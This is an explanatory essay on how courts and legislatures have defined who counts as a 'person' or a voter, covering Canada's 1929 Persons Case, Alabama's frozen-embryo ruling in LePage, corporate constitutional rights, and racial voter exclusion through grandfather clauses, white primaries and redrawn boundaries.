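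The historical evidence against the women was considerable. Earlier laws had also used "persons" for members of colonial councils, and an archivist who checked the membership lists up to 1867 found no women. Sankey called the exclusion "a relic of days more barbarous than ours" and replied that custom would have stopped women from claiming a seat, so the absence of claims was weak evidence of their legal position. A debate he mentioned supports him. In May 1867, about two months after the Act passed, John Stuart Mill tried to give British women the vote by replacing "man" with "person" in a bill before Parliament. The proposal failed, but it would have made little sense if "person" could refer only to men.

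The judgment is famous for describing the Act as "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". Later Canadian judges used the phrase to justify reading the constitution in the light of changing conditions. Sankey used it more modestly in 1929, to prefer a generous reading to a narrow and technical one, and he accepted that judges must go by what Parliament said, not what it might have intended. Of the five reasons he listed at the end, the first was that the Act was meant to give a developing country a constitution, and the other four concerned the meaning of words.

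He also stressed that nobody had a right to be a senator. The ruling allowed the government to appoint women, and in February 1930 it made Cairine Wilson the first woman senator.

### An 1872 statute and a freezer in Mobile

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins eggs and sperm outside the body and then transfers an embryo to the uterus. Piatt and Goldsmith (2024) explain in a university memo, *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.*, that doctors typically create several embryos because some will fail to implant or be miscarried. Clinics can freeze the rest and store them for decades.

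In December 2020 a hospital patient in Mobile, Alabama, walked through an unsecured door into a fertility clinic in the same building and lifted several embryos out of storage. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the patient dropped the embryos, destroying them. Three couples sued the clinic and the hospital's owner under the state's Wrongful Death of a Minor Act of 1872. The Act allows parents to seek punitive damages when a wrongful act or negligence causes the death of a "minor child", but it does not define that term.

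The couples also sued for negligence, but Alabama does not allow compensation for the loss of a human life. The defendants argued that the wrongful-death claim failed because the embryos were not children, and that the negligence claim failed because they were human lives. The trial judge dismissed both claims. One couple still had claims for breach of contract and mishandled property, but the other two couples had no claims left.

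In *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* (2024), the Supreme Court of Alabama revived the wrongful-death claims by seven votes to two. It was the first American court to treat frozen embryos as children under a wrongful-death statute, according to *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024), published by the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association.

Both sides agreed that a human life begins at fertilisation, and neither challenged a 2011 ruling that the Act covers an unborn child at any stage of pregnancy. Justice Jay Mitchell, writing for six justices, therefore asked whether the Act contained an "unwritten exception" for unborn children outside the womb, and found none. He cited modern dictionaries that define "child" to include the unborn, and Webster's dictionary of 1864, which defined "to be with child" as being pregnant. If the word were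 ambiguous, he added, a 2018 amendment to the state constitution would settle the matter, because it makes protecting "the rights of the unborn child" public policy.

The defendants pointed to Alabama's homicide statute, which since 2006 has defined a person to include "an unborn child in utero" (in the womb). The court had relied on that definition in 2011 when it extended the civil Act. Mitchell answered that the criminal definition is only a minimum, since people are often liable in civil court for conduct that isn't a crime.

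Justice Greg Cook, dissenting, asked how readers would have understood "child" in 1872. Under the common law, killing a fetus was not homicide unless it was born alive before it died, and in 1926 the court had refused to apply the Act to injuries before birth. According to the 1864 dictionary, people applied the word "child" to infants "from their birth". Cook objected that calling the issue an exception assumed that the word already covered embryos, since otherwise no exception would be needed.

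Justice Brady Mendheim agreed with that objection but still voted for the parents. He wrote that IVF was impossible for a century after 1872, so the answer could hardly be "clear". He sided with the parents because judges had long ago taken over extending the Act. In 1972 they applied it to a child who was injured in the womb and died after birth, and in 1974 to a stillborn child. In 1993 they refused to include a fetus too young to survive outside the womb, but they reversed that position in 2011. The relevant words stayed the same throughout, which counts against Mitchell's claim that their meaning is plain.

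Mitchell's strongest point was that once the Act covers an embryo in the womb a few days after fertilisation, a court needs a reason to treat a similar embryo in a freezer differently. The couples also argued that the clinic's reading might leave a baby grown to term in an artificial womb unprotected. Mendheim replied that no such womb exists and that nobody wants to leave such a child unprotected. Cook drew the line at the womb because the legislature had drawn it there in 2006. That line also has some logic, since a frozen embryo cannot develop unless someone decides to transfer it.

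Chief Justice Tom Parker relied more heavily on the 2018 amendment. Citing Genesis, Aquinas and Calvin, he wrote that voters had adopted a "theologically based view of the sanctity of life" that limited what the legislature could do. No other justice joined his opinion. Cook replied that the 2018 amendment could not change what a statute had meant in 1872 and mentioned neither frozen embryos nor lawsuits for money.

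Federal law left Alabama's judges free to decide either way. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court examined the uses of "person" in the Constitution, much as Sankey had done with the Canadian Act, and found that nearly every one could apply only after birth. It held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment does not include the unborn, and conceded that the argument for a right to abortion would fail if it did. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled *Roe* on abortion but took no position on when prenatal life acquires rights. Mitchell cited *Dobbs* as evidence that eighteenth-century lawyers saw the unborn as living persons, while Cook cited it to support the principle that legislatures should settle such questions.

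### The clinics stop and the legislature responds

The ruling exposed clinics to punitive damages for any embryo that died through negligence. Five days later the University of Alabama at Birmingham's health system paused IVF, and two other providers soon did the same. Some patients already in treatment had to wait or go to another state.

On 6 March 2024, less than three weeks after the ruling, Governor Kay Ivey signed an immunity law. It protects anyone who provides or receives IVF services from lawsuits and prosecution over the damage or death of an embryo, except in cases already under way. It gives makers of IVF equipment narrower protection. The legislature did not adopt one member's proposal to declare that an embryo outside the womb is not an unborn child. A frozen embryo in Alabama is therefore still a "child" under the 1872 Act, though its parents can rarely sue the clinic that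 destroys it. Future patients may be worse off than before the ruling, because the immunity also covers negligence claims that they could previously have tried to bring.

Two of the providers resumed treatment within days. The hospital in Mobile announced it would stop offering IVF at the end of 2024 because of litigation concerns. In May 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama refused to rehear the case. Justice Will Sellers, the other dissenter, objected that the ruling had disrupted the treatment of people who took no part in the case and had no chance to be heard. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the clinic's appeal that October. The Alabama court made corrections to its opinion as late as October 2025 but did not change the holding. The immunity law could be vulnerable if a later majority adopts Parker's view that the 2018 amendment restricts the legislature.

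Florida Voters Against Extremism and Liberty Counsel, which opposed an abortion-rights amendment in Florida, soon tried to use the definition there by citing the ruling in a *Notice of Supplemental Authority* to the state's Supreme Court. The Alabama judges had interpreted only an Alabama statute. The Florida court let the amendment go to a vote.

### Expectation, meaning and purpose

The three ways of reading an old law give different results in the two disputes:

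| Question | "Persons" in Canada, 1867 | "Minor child" in Alabama, 1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the authors expect to cover? | Almost certainly only men | Probably children already born, and certainly not frozen embryos |
| What could the word ordinarily mean? | People of either sex | A born child, and in some uses one in the womb |
| What was the law for? | To give a developing country a constitution | To prevent homicides, according to its original title |

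If courts had followed the lawmakers' expectations, they would have excluded both groups. This approach lets lawmakers know what they are voting for and stops judges from extending a law to suit themselves. But it also preserves every exclusion the lawmakers took for granted.

Cook used a slightly different test, asking what the words meant to readers at the time. A word can apply to people whom nobody expected it to help. In 1867 a woman was a person in ordinary English, even if nobody expected to see one in the Senate. Cook argued that the ordinary meaning of "minor child" in 1872 did not include an embryo. Someone could therefore apply his test and accept both Sankey's ruling and Cook's dissent.

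Knowing a law's purpose does not always settle whom it covers. A law against homicide should protect everyone who can be a victim of homicide, but the dispute was over who can be a victim. Sankey's aim of giving Canada a workable constitution favoured a generous reading, but did not determine who should benefit from it.

Sankey's contrast between "persons" and "male" is easier to check, and Mitchell could have made a similar argument. Alabama's legislators wrote "in utero" into the homicide law in 2006 and into an abortion law in 2019, but never into the 1872 Act. The argument would be weaker in Alabama, though, because Sankey was comparing sections of a single Act, whereas Alabama's narrower definitions came more than 130 years after the word they would be used to interpret.

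In all five rulings, from *Minor* to *LePage*, the side that had to prove its case lost. American, British and Canadian judges required women to show that the law clearly included them. Sankey required their opponents to show that it excluded them, and Mitchell required the clinic to find an exception for embryos in storage. The burden may not have caused these results, since judges may place it on whichever side they already find less convincing. Still, they have less room to do that when the drafter says how to resolve doubtful cases. Mitchell thought Alabama's 2018 amendment gave such an instruction, but its text doesn't mention how to interpret statutes, and several of his colleagues disagreed.

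### Who gains and who pays

Opening the Senate to women placed little burden on other people beyond some competition for seats. The women also spoke for themselves, and those who became senators would exercise authority in their own names. An embryo can't give instructions, so widening "child" to include it can give it protection but not authority, and other people must decide what that protection requires and bear the burden. In *LePage* the parents sued partly as "next friends" of their embryos, a role similar to a guardian's.

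The parents' wishes differed from an embryo's interest in surviving. In their contracts with the clinic, one couple had chosen to have any embryos destroyed after five years, and another had agreed to donate theirs to research that would destroy them. Mitchell left the trial court to decide whether these contracts barred the claims. The parents could still reasonably object to losing, through carelessness, embryos they had the right to make decisions about. But that complaint seems closer to a claim for negligence than to one for the death of a child, and Cook would have let their negligence claims proceed.

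Treating embryos purely as property is also uncomfortable. In 2023 a Virginia judge held that a divorced couple's frozen embryos could count as goods for a court to divide, relying partly on nineteenth-century law that classed slaves as goods. In 2025 another judge in the same court dismissed the case and criticised that reasoning.

People who believe that embryos have the same moral status as born children have a good reply to complaints about cost. Freeing slaves cost slaveholders money, and that was no reason to keep anyone enslaved. If an embryo is a child, the expense of storing it safely doesn't justify leaving it unprotected. Its age and location are also no better reasons to exclude it than sex was to exclude women. *In IVF Case, Alabama Supreme Court Protects Life from Conception* (2024), from the Christian legal advocacy group ADF, called the ruling "a victory for life".

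Opponents can reject the premise. The embryos in Mobile were a few days old when the clinic froze them, and the first precursor of a nervous system appears at about 14 days, so they could not yet feel or want anything. If that matters morally, the people with most at stake were patients hoping for children. Cook predicted that no rational clinic would keep freezing embryos under the threat of punitive damages, and that fewer babies would be born. Parker thought clinics could adapt, as in Australia and New Zealand, where he said doctors usually create one embryo at a time. Alabama's medical association disputed that IVF done this way would be practical or safe. The immunity law removed most of the threat before anyone could test these predictions.

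## How corporations gained some of the rights of persons

The US Supreme Court gave no reasons when it first accepted that a corporation, an organisation the law treats as a single person, was a "person" protected by the Fourteenth Amendment. By contrast, judges in the disputes over women and embryos explained why a word did or did not cover each group.

### One owner that outlives its members

Suppose 200 townspeople each pay $500 to build a toll bridge. If they own it together as individuals, they may need 200 signatures to sell a strip of land, an unpaid supplier may have to sue all of them, and when one of them dies, that person's share passes to heirs. If they form a corporation, it owns the bridge, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name, through authorized officers. It still owns the bridge when members die or sell their shares. Most business corporations also give their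 members limited liability, so if the bridge collapses and the corporation can't pay the damages, each member normally loses only the $500.

None of this requires anyone to believe that the company thinks or feels. The philosopher John Dewey suggested in 1926 that "person" in law could mean a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". The legal scholar Eric Orts, who quotes Dewey in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons*, warns that even lawyers confuse this technical sense with the everyday one, in which only people are persons.

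An early American dispute over what a state may do to a corporation concerned Dartmouth College, which the English king had chartered in 1769. Its trustees later allied themselves with the Federalist Party. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, the rival Jeffersonians won New Hampshire's elections in 1816 and passed a law creating a board of overseers appointed by the governor. The old trustees sued. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts.

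Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", with only the properties that its charter gives it. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) notes that scholars of corporate law have focused on this passage. People often quote it to show that a state has complete power over a corporation, although Marshall was protecting a corporation from a state. Justice Joseph Story, concurring, pointed out that a legislature granting a charter could reserve the power to change it later, and many states did so from then on.

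### A railroad's tax bill

California's constitution of 1879 let most property owners, but not railroads, subtract a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. The owner of a farm worth $10,000 with a $6,000 mortgage paid tax on $4,000, and the lender paid tax on the rest. A railroad with property of the same value and the same debt paid tax on the full $10,000. The Southern Pacific and other railroads refused to pay, arguing that the rule violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws.

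San Mateo County sued the Southern Pacific, and in the *Railroad Tax Cases* (1882) a federal circuit court in California ruled for the railroad. Stephen Field, a Supreme Court justice who also heard cases in that court, reasoned that a company's property belongs in substance to its members. He thought it would be strange if people lost constitutional protection by forming a corporation.

The county took the case to the Supreme Court, where Roscoe Conkling argued for the railroad in December 1882. Conkling was a former senator who had sat on the committee that drafted the amendment after the Civil War. Earlier that year, he had turned down a seat on the Court. He presented the committee's unpublished journal and implied that the drafters had chosen "person" over "citizen" partly to protect companies from unfair state taxes.

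Some historians believed Conkling, including Charles and Mary Beard, who in 1927 treated his story as evidence of a hidden plan to help business. In 1938 Howard Jay Graham compared Conkling's speech with the journal and concluded that Conkling had misrepresented it. The committee's drafts on equal protection had used "persons" from the first, so nobody had changed the wording to include companies. The drafters also had a simpler reason to prefer "person", because it protects people who are not citizens. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court relied on that word to protect Chinese laundry owners in San Francisco.

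The drafters' expectations don't settle what "person" meant, as the dispute over Canada's Senate showed. In 1871 Congress provided that "person" in federal statutes could include corporations, so lawyers of the time were used to the broad sense. But the amendment begins by making citizens of "persons born or naturalized" in the United States, and only human beings can be born or naturalized. William Woods, a lower-court judge who later joined the Supreme Court, relied on this wording when he held in the early 1870s that the amendment did not protect corporations.

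### How a remark became a precedent

The Supreme Court dismissed the San Mateo case in 1885 because the railroad had paid the taxes. A similar case from Santa Clara County reached the justices in January 1886. According to the official report of *Santa Clara vs Southern Pacific*, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced before the lawyers began that the Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause "applies to these corporations". He added, "We are all of opinion that it does." Woods was one of the nine justices, and he never explained in an opinion why he had changed his mind.

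That May, a unanimous Court decided the case on other grounds, in an opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. A state board had valued the railroad's property for tax and included the fences along the track, which under California law county officials were supposed to assess. Nobody could separate the value of the fences from the total, so the whole assessment was invalid. Harlan wrote that the Court therefore did not need to decide the "grave questions of constitutional law". Field complained in a companion case that his colleagues had avoided those questions.

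Bancroft Davis, the official who prepared the Court's decisions for publication, wrote to ask Waite whether his note of the remark was accurate. Waite replied that it was accurate enough and left Davis to decide whether to mention the remark, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question". Davis printed it and opened his headnote, the summary above the opinion, with the statement that corporations are persons under the equal protection clause. A headnote has no legal force, as the Court explained in a 1906 case.

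By then, the Court's justices had treated the point as settled for years. In 1888 Justice Field wrote that there was "no doubt" that "person" included a private corporation, and in 1889 he cited *Santa Clara* as the case that decided this. Justice William Douglas objected in 1949 that the Court had offered "no history, logic or reason" for this view.

Waite did make the remark and apparently spoke for all his colleagues, so it is unfair that some popular accounts blame Davis for inventing the rule. The justices had also heard Conkling argue the question at length three years earlier. But because they never published their reasons, they never said which rights corporations should have or what limits those rights should have.

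### Who used the amendment

Justice Hugo Black wanted to reverse the rule. In *Connecticut General Life Insurance Co. v. Johnson* (1938), he dissented alone when the Court struck down a California tax on an insurance company. He wrote that the people had been told the Fourteenth Amendment's purpose was to protect "weak and helpless human beings". By his count, more than half of the Supreme Court cases that applied the amendment in its first fifty years involved corporations seeking its benefits, and less than half of one per cent involved the protection of Black people.

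The second figure looks too low. In 1912 the lawyer Charles Wallace Collins published a count of 604 Fourteenth Amendment cases, of which 312 concerned corporations and 28 concerned Black Americans. Cases concerning Black Americans, for whom the amendment was mainly written, were therefore nearly 5% of the total, but there were still about eleven times as many concerning corporations.

Money explains part of this gap. Railroads faced taxes and regulations in every state they crossed and could pay for test cases until they won one. The Southern Pacific's lawyers in *Santa Clara* included two sitting senators. Few Black people in the South could afford to take a case to the Supreme Court, and those who sued risked violence at home.

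The justices were also more receptive to companies than to Black Americans. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), they held that Louisiana could make Black and white passengers ride in separate railway carriages. Eight months later, in *Gulf, Colorado and Santa Fe Railway v. Ellis*, they struck down a Texas law that made railroads pay up to $10 towards the legal fees of people who won small claims against them. They held that the law denied railroads equal protection by singling them out.

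### One right at a time

Counting as a "person" under one clause did not give corporations every right that people have, and they gained some rights without counting as persons. In 1844, the Supreme Court allowed corporations to be treated as "citizens" who could sue in federal court. Thirteen years later, it decided that Dred Scott could not be a citizen for that purpose. In 1869, it held that corporations were not citizens under a different clause, which protects people who do business in other states.

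In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court granted corporations one constitutional right and denied them another. A grand jury investigating the tobacco trade had ordered Edwin Hale, a company officer, to produce many of the company's papers. Justice Henry Brown held that a corporation has no right to refuse to incriminate itself. He called it "a creature of the State" and reasoned that the government must be able to check whether a corporation has abused its powers. But he also called it "an association of individuals under an assumed name" and held that it kept the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, which the demand for papers had violated by being too broad.

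Brown's two descriptions are the main competing grounds for deciding what rights a corporation has. If it is a creature of the state, lawmakers can presumably withhold any right they choose, but if it represents the people behind it, taking away its rights may take away theirs.

*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) relied mainly on the second ground. Citizens United, a non-profit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred corporations from using their own funds for such broadcasts shortly before an election. The Court struck down the restriction by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy described corporations as associations of citizens and held that the government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a corporation. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens replied that corporations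 cannot vote or run for office, and that shareholders may disagree with the politics their money pays for. The ruling left in place a separate ban on corporate donations to federal candidates.

A year later, in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the justices unanimously rejected AT&T's attempt to block the release of government records about it under an exemption for "personal privacy". The statute defined "person" to include corporations, so the company argued that "personal" must include them too. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that adjectives don't always match the meaning of their related nouns, as "crabbed" has little to do with crabs, and that "personal" in ordinary English refers to human beings.

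In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the central difficulty was deciding whose interests count as those of the "people behind" a company. A federal statute protects a "person's" exercise of religion. The family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with more than 13,000 employees, objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives in the company's health insurance plan. The Court ruled five to four for the company. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that protecting the company protected the people who owned and controlled it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought this neglected employees who did not share the owners' faith. She also observed that owners incorporate to separate themselves from a company's debts, and asked why the separation should hold only when it helps them.

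Neither ground reliably predicts who wins. Marshall, for example, called Dartmouth College a creature of law but still protected it. Dewey noticed in 1926 that lawyers used the same theory of corporations to reach opposite results.

The strict version of the creature view would also have harmed some of the people the Fourteenth Amendment was written for. In 1956 Alabama tried to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights group incorporated in New York, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state judge ordered it to hand over its membership lists. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court let the group refuse by asserting its members' rights. The "people behind" theory fits these members, who had joined to advance a shared cause and would have faced reprisals if named, better than it fits shareholders who may not know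 what their company spends on elections.

### Montana and Hawaii redefine corporate powers

Some states have recently returned to the creature view to limit corporate political spending. They can't overrule *Citizens United*, so they are trying to change the powers that corporations have. On 14 May 2026 Hawaii enacted Act 11, *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026). The state had previously given corporations "the same powers as an individual" to carry out their business. The Act keeps nearly all of those powers but, from 1 July 2027, excludes the power to spend money on candidates or ballot measures. It relies on the state's reserved authority to withdraw privileges, which is the kind of authority Story had recommended that states reserve.

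Montana's version began as a proposed constitutional amendment. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) described a draft that would revoke all corporate powers and then grant them again, except the power to spend on politics. The state's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, found the proposal legally insufficient and the Montana Supreme Court agreed, according to MTPR's *Ballot initiative to restrict 'dark money' in Montana elections advances* (2026). Its backers responded by turning it into an ordinary statute, Initiative 194. *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (Mabie, 2026) reports that voters approved it on 3 November by 65% to 34%, with 97% of votes counted.

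Under the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)*, an "artificial person" that spends money on an election forfeits its limited liability and other privileges under Montana law. To get them back, it must at least give up the full amount it spent and certify that it will comply in future. Political committees, news organisations and people acting as individuals are exempt.

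Tom Moore, whose white paper helped inspire the initiative, told reporters that no court has held that a state must give corporations the power to spend on politics. *Citizens United* concerned corporations that already had this power. The distinction is real, but Kennedy's opinion in that case poses a serious obstacle to it. Quoting an earlier dissent, he wrote that a state cannot demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in exchange for the advantages of incorporation. If a state may not take away a right in exchange for limited liability, it is hard to see why it could do so by defining the right as a power it never granted. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) makes a similar objection to reclassifying speech as a revocable "power". A legislature could use the same method to deny newspaper companies the power to criticise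 the governor.

The drafting adds to the suspicion because the new definition works mainly as a ban on one activity. Hawaii's list of corporate powers still includes making charitable donations and doing almost anything else that furthers the business. Under the definition, a newspaper company may publish an editorial backing a candidate, but a bakery may not pay to print the same words as an advertisement.

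Both laws also reach corporations that the state did not create. Montana's initiative treats an out-of-state company as doing business in Montana if it spends money on a Montana election, even if it does nothing else there. Without this rule, a company could incorporate in Delaware and keep spending, but the rule weakens the argument that the state is only defining the corporations it creates. Hawaii's legislators evidently considered their Act's rule on out-of-state corporations essential, since the whole Act becomes invalid if a final court ruling strikes down or limits that rule.

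Supporters can answer that individuals keep all their rights and may spend their own money. Individual spending is also the plan's main practical limit. Move to Amend, a group that supports the Montana initiative but wants to end corporate constitutional rights altogether, points out that wealthy individuals could spend more to replace the lost corporate money.

Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026) reported that supporters were working on such limits in 23 states. *Oregon ballot initiative would skirt Citizens United, ban corporate money from elections* (VanderHart, 2026) describes a proposal in Oregon. In Hawaii, a local think tank and the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business group, have each sued. The Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) defends Americans' right to speak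 together through organisations. As of 13 November, a federal judge had not yet ruled on either request to block the Act, according to *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026).

Several non-profit groups and the Montana Republican Party challenged Initiative 194 on the night it passed. The party is not a corporation, but it benefits from corporate spending (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*). The initiative makes the attorney general, Knudsen, responsible for enforcing it, but he will not defend it in court (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*). Its sponsors have asked to defend it instead (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

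The judge, Brian Morris, has ruled on corporate political spending before (O'Brien, 2026, *Citizens United and the judge hearing Mont. ban on corporate political money*). In 2011, as a member of Montana's Supreme Court, he joined a decision upholding the state's 1912 ban on such spending. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision the following year, though the 1912 law prohibited the spending directly and did not redefine corporate powers.

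## How voters were excluded by redrawing categories and city limits

Montana and Hawaii responded to a court ruling by rewriting a definition. Southern states had long rewritten definitions to keep Black people from voting, and legislators have drawn boundaries for similar purposes. The use of boundaries is easier to follow because simple arithmetic shows their effect.

Suppose a town has 50 voters, of whom 30 support party A and 20 support party B. The town elects a council from five districts of ten voters each, and the party with more supporters in a district wins that district's seat. The table gives A's supporters first and B's second.

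| Aim of the lines | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every seat for A | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | A 5, B 0 |
| Seats in proportion to votes | 10–0 | 10–0 | 10–0 | 0–10 | 0–10 | A 3, B 2 |
| A majority for B | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 9–1 | 9–1 | A 2, B 3 |

The lines in the top row spread B's supporters so thinly that their 20 votes elect nobody, which election lawyers call cracking. The lines in the bottom row pack 18 of A's supporters into two districts, where six in each would have been enough to win. The other 12 lose narrowly everywhere else, so B controls the council with 40% of the vote. No candidate in the middle row faces a real contest, though that row looks fairest.

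None of these results proves that anyone cheated. If four in every ten neighbours supported B throughout the town, a clerk who drew five square districts would give A every seat without meaning to. Anyone who groups people before counting their preferences has similar power over the result, including a developer that surveys people to decide whose values an AI follows.

### Oklahoma's grandfather clause

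The Fifteenth Amendment forbade states to deny the vote by race, so states that wanted to exclude Black voters used proxies for race, such as poll taxes and literacy tests. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), notes that Louisiana's rules cut the number of registered Black voters from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

A literacy test meant to keep Black people from voting also excludes white people who can't read. A grandfather clause lets them back in. In 1910 Oklahoma began to require voters to read and write a section of the state constitution, but it exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866, anyone who had lived abroad at that time, and the descendants of both. Very few Black Americans could vote on that date, four years before the Fifteenth Amendment, so the exemption helped white voters almost exclusively.

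In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court struck the clause down. Chief Justice Edward White could find no reason to pick a date before the Fifteenth Amendment except to avoid what the amendment required.

Oklahoma replaced its grandfather clause with a new registration law in 1916. Anyone who had voted in 1914, when the clause was still in force, stayed registered automatically. Most other eligible people had 12 days to register or lose the vote for good. The Supreme Court did not strike down the law until *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), when Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination".

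Judges could recognise both rules as proxies because the dates in them had no other plausible purpose. A literacy test that applied to everyone on paper was harder to challenge, since a state could say it wanted informed voters and leave local registrars to decide who passed. Congress, rather than the courts, banned such tests through the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and its later amendments.

### The white primary in Texas

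The Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments restrict states, not private groups, and Texas Democrats relied on that distinction for three decades. Their candidates nearly always won the general election, so the Democratic primary usually decided who took office. *The White Primary Rulings* (Klarman, 2001) traces how the power to decide who could vote in the primary moved from one body to another in response to Supreme Court rulings.

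The Texas legislature held that power at first, and in 1923 it passed a law barring Black people from Democratic primaries. L. A. Nixon, a Black doctor in El Paso, sued the officials who turned him away, and in *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927) the Court ruled for him unanimously. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion ran to only two pages, because a state law that excluded voters by race plainly violated the Fourteenth Amendment. No other state had such a law. Elsewhere in the South, Democrats excluded Black voters by party rule, which the decision did not affect.

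The Texas legislature then let each party's executive committee decide who could vote in its primaries, and the Democratic committee promptly limited them to white people. Nixon sued again. In *Nixon v. Condon* (1932), the Court struck this rule down too, but only by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if a party had any inherent power to choose its members, that power belonged to its convention. The committee got its power from a statute, so it was acting for the state.

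The ruling strongly implied that the party could exclude Black voters if it acted without direction from a statute. Three weeks later, the Democrats' state convention did so by passing a resolution that admitted only white citizens. In *Grovey v. Townsend* (1935), the Court unanimously allowed the exclusion as the act of a private association. Justice Owen Roberts acknowledged that Texas law required primaries and regulated how parties ran them, but he stressed that the state did not pay for them or supply and count the ballots. As Klarman points out, Roberts never satisfactorily explained why those facts mattered more than the state's requirement and regulation of primaries. Courts had already struck down white primaries in Virginia and Florida because the government there paid for them. If those rulings had led many Black people to vote, the two states could probably have evaded them by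 making the parties pay for the primaries.

In *United States v. Classic* (1941), a case about election fraud in Louisiana, the Court changed its approach and began to consider the role a primary played in an election. It held that Congress could regulate a primary if state law made the primary an integral part of choosing officials, or if the primary "effectively controls the choice" in practice.

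In *Smith v. Allwright* (1944), the Court overruled *Grovey* by eight votes to one. Election officials in Houston had refused to give Lonnie Smith a ballot in the 1940 Democratic primary. According to the text on FindLaw, Justice Stanley Reed thought the difference between a committee's resolution and a convention's was too slight to justify opposite results. Texas law set the rules for the party's primary and kept nearly everyone except party nominees off the general election ballot, so the party was acting as an agency of the state.

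Roberts, the only dissenter, objected that neither the Texas statutes nor the party's resolution had changed since *Grovey*. He wrote that the new ruling made the Court's decisions resemble a railway ticket "good for this day and train only". He had a point, because by 1944 only two of the nine justices who had decided *Grovey* remained, and only one of them, Harlan Fiske Stone, had changed his mind. Klarman suspects that the war against Nazi Germany also made the exclusion harder to defend. A better legal test therefore explains only part of the result.

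Reed's opinion still left a loophole, because he relied heavily on the laws that regulated the party. South Carolina's legislature repealed about 150 such laws within weeks, hoping to make the primary a private event. In 1947 a federal judge, J. Waties Waring, called it "pure sophistry" to say that this had changed anything, since the Democratic primary still decided who governed the state. An appeals court agreed.

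*Terry v. Adams* (1953) concerned the Jaybird Democratic Association, a private club of white voters in Fort Bend County, Texas. Since 1889 the club had held its own vote before the official primary, and its winners went on to win the primary and then the general election. No statute governed the club, and it had not been founded to evade *Smith*, but several justices worried that other counties would copy it if the Court allowed it. The Court ruled against the Jaybirds eight to one.

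The eight justices did not agree on a reason, and the question was hard. People who meet to agree on a candidate are exercising a constitutional freedom, even if their motives are ugly. If the test is whether a private group's choice settles an election, judges must decide how much influence makes the group part of the government. The earlier test, based on which body had made the rule, was easier to apply, but Texas had already shown that it was also easy to evade.

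Klarman finds that *Herndon* and *Condon* had little, if any, direct effect on Black voting, while *Smith* began a political revolution in Southern cities. In the rural South, local resistance largely cancelled out the effect of *Smith*.

### A city with 28 sides

In 1957, as more Black residents of Tuskegee registered to vote, Alabama's legislature excluded people from city elections by moving the city limits, without changing who was eligible to vote. The U.S. Supreme Court described the old city as a square and the new one as "a strangely irregular twenty-eight-sided figure". Charles Gomillion, a professor at Tuskegee Institute, and other Black residents sued. They said the new boundary removed all but four or five of the city's roughly 400 Black voters and no white voters.

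The lower courts dismissed the case because states have wide power over city boundaries. One appeals judge, John Brown, dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gomillion v. Lightfoot*, he thought the boundary's shape alone made the racial purpose obvious.

The Supreme Court unanimously revived the lawsuit in *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960). Frankfurter wrote that the residents' figures, if proven, would be "tantamount for all practical purposes to a mathematical demonstration" that Alabama had drawn the line to fence out Black voters. The officials' lawyers had suggested no other reason for the shape. Frankfurter had long argued that judges should stay out of disputes over electoral districts, but he thought this case was different because the state had taken the city vote away from one race.

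### Effect, purpose and unusual procedure

Frankfurter could infer the purpose because the effect was extreme and the new boundary was bizarrely different from the old one. Ordinary redistricting rarely leaves such clear evidence. A lopsided result may reflect where people live, as with the clerk's neat squares, and legislators with an unlawful purpose don't often write it down.

Departures from normal practice can suggest that mapmakers had a particular purpose, but they don't show what it was. States usually redraw congressional districts just after the census, in years ending in 1 or 2 (Votebeat, 2026). Under pressure from President Trump, Republicans in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina departed from that schedule before the 2026 elections to try to win more seats. That aim differs from reducing the influence of Black voters, even if the same lines do both.

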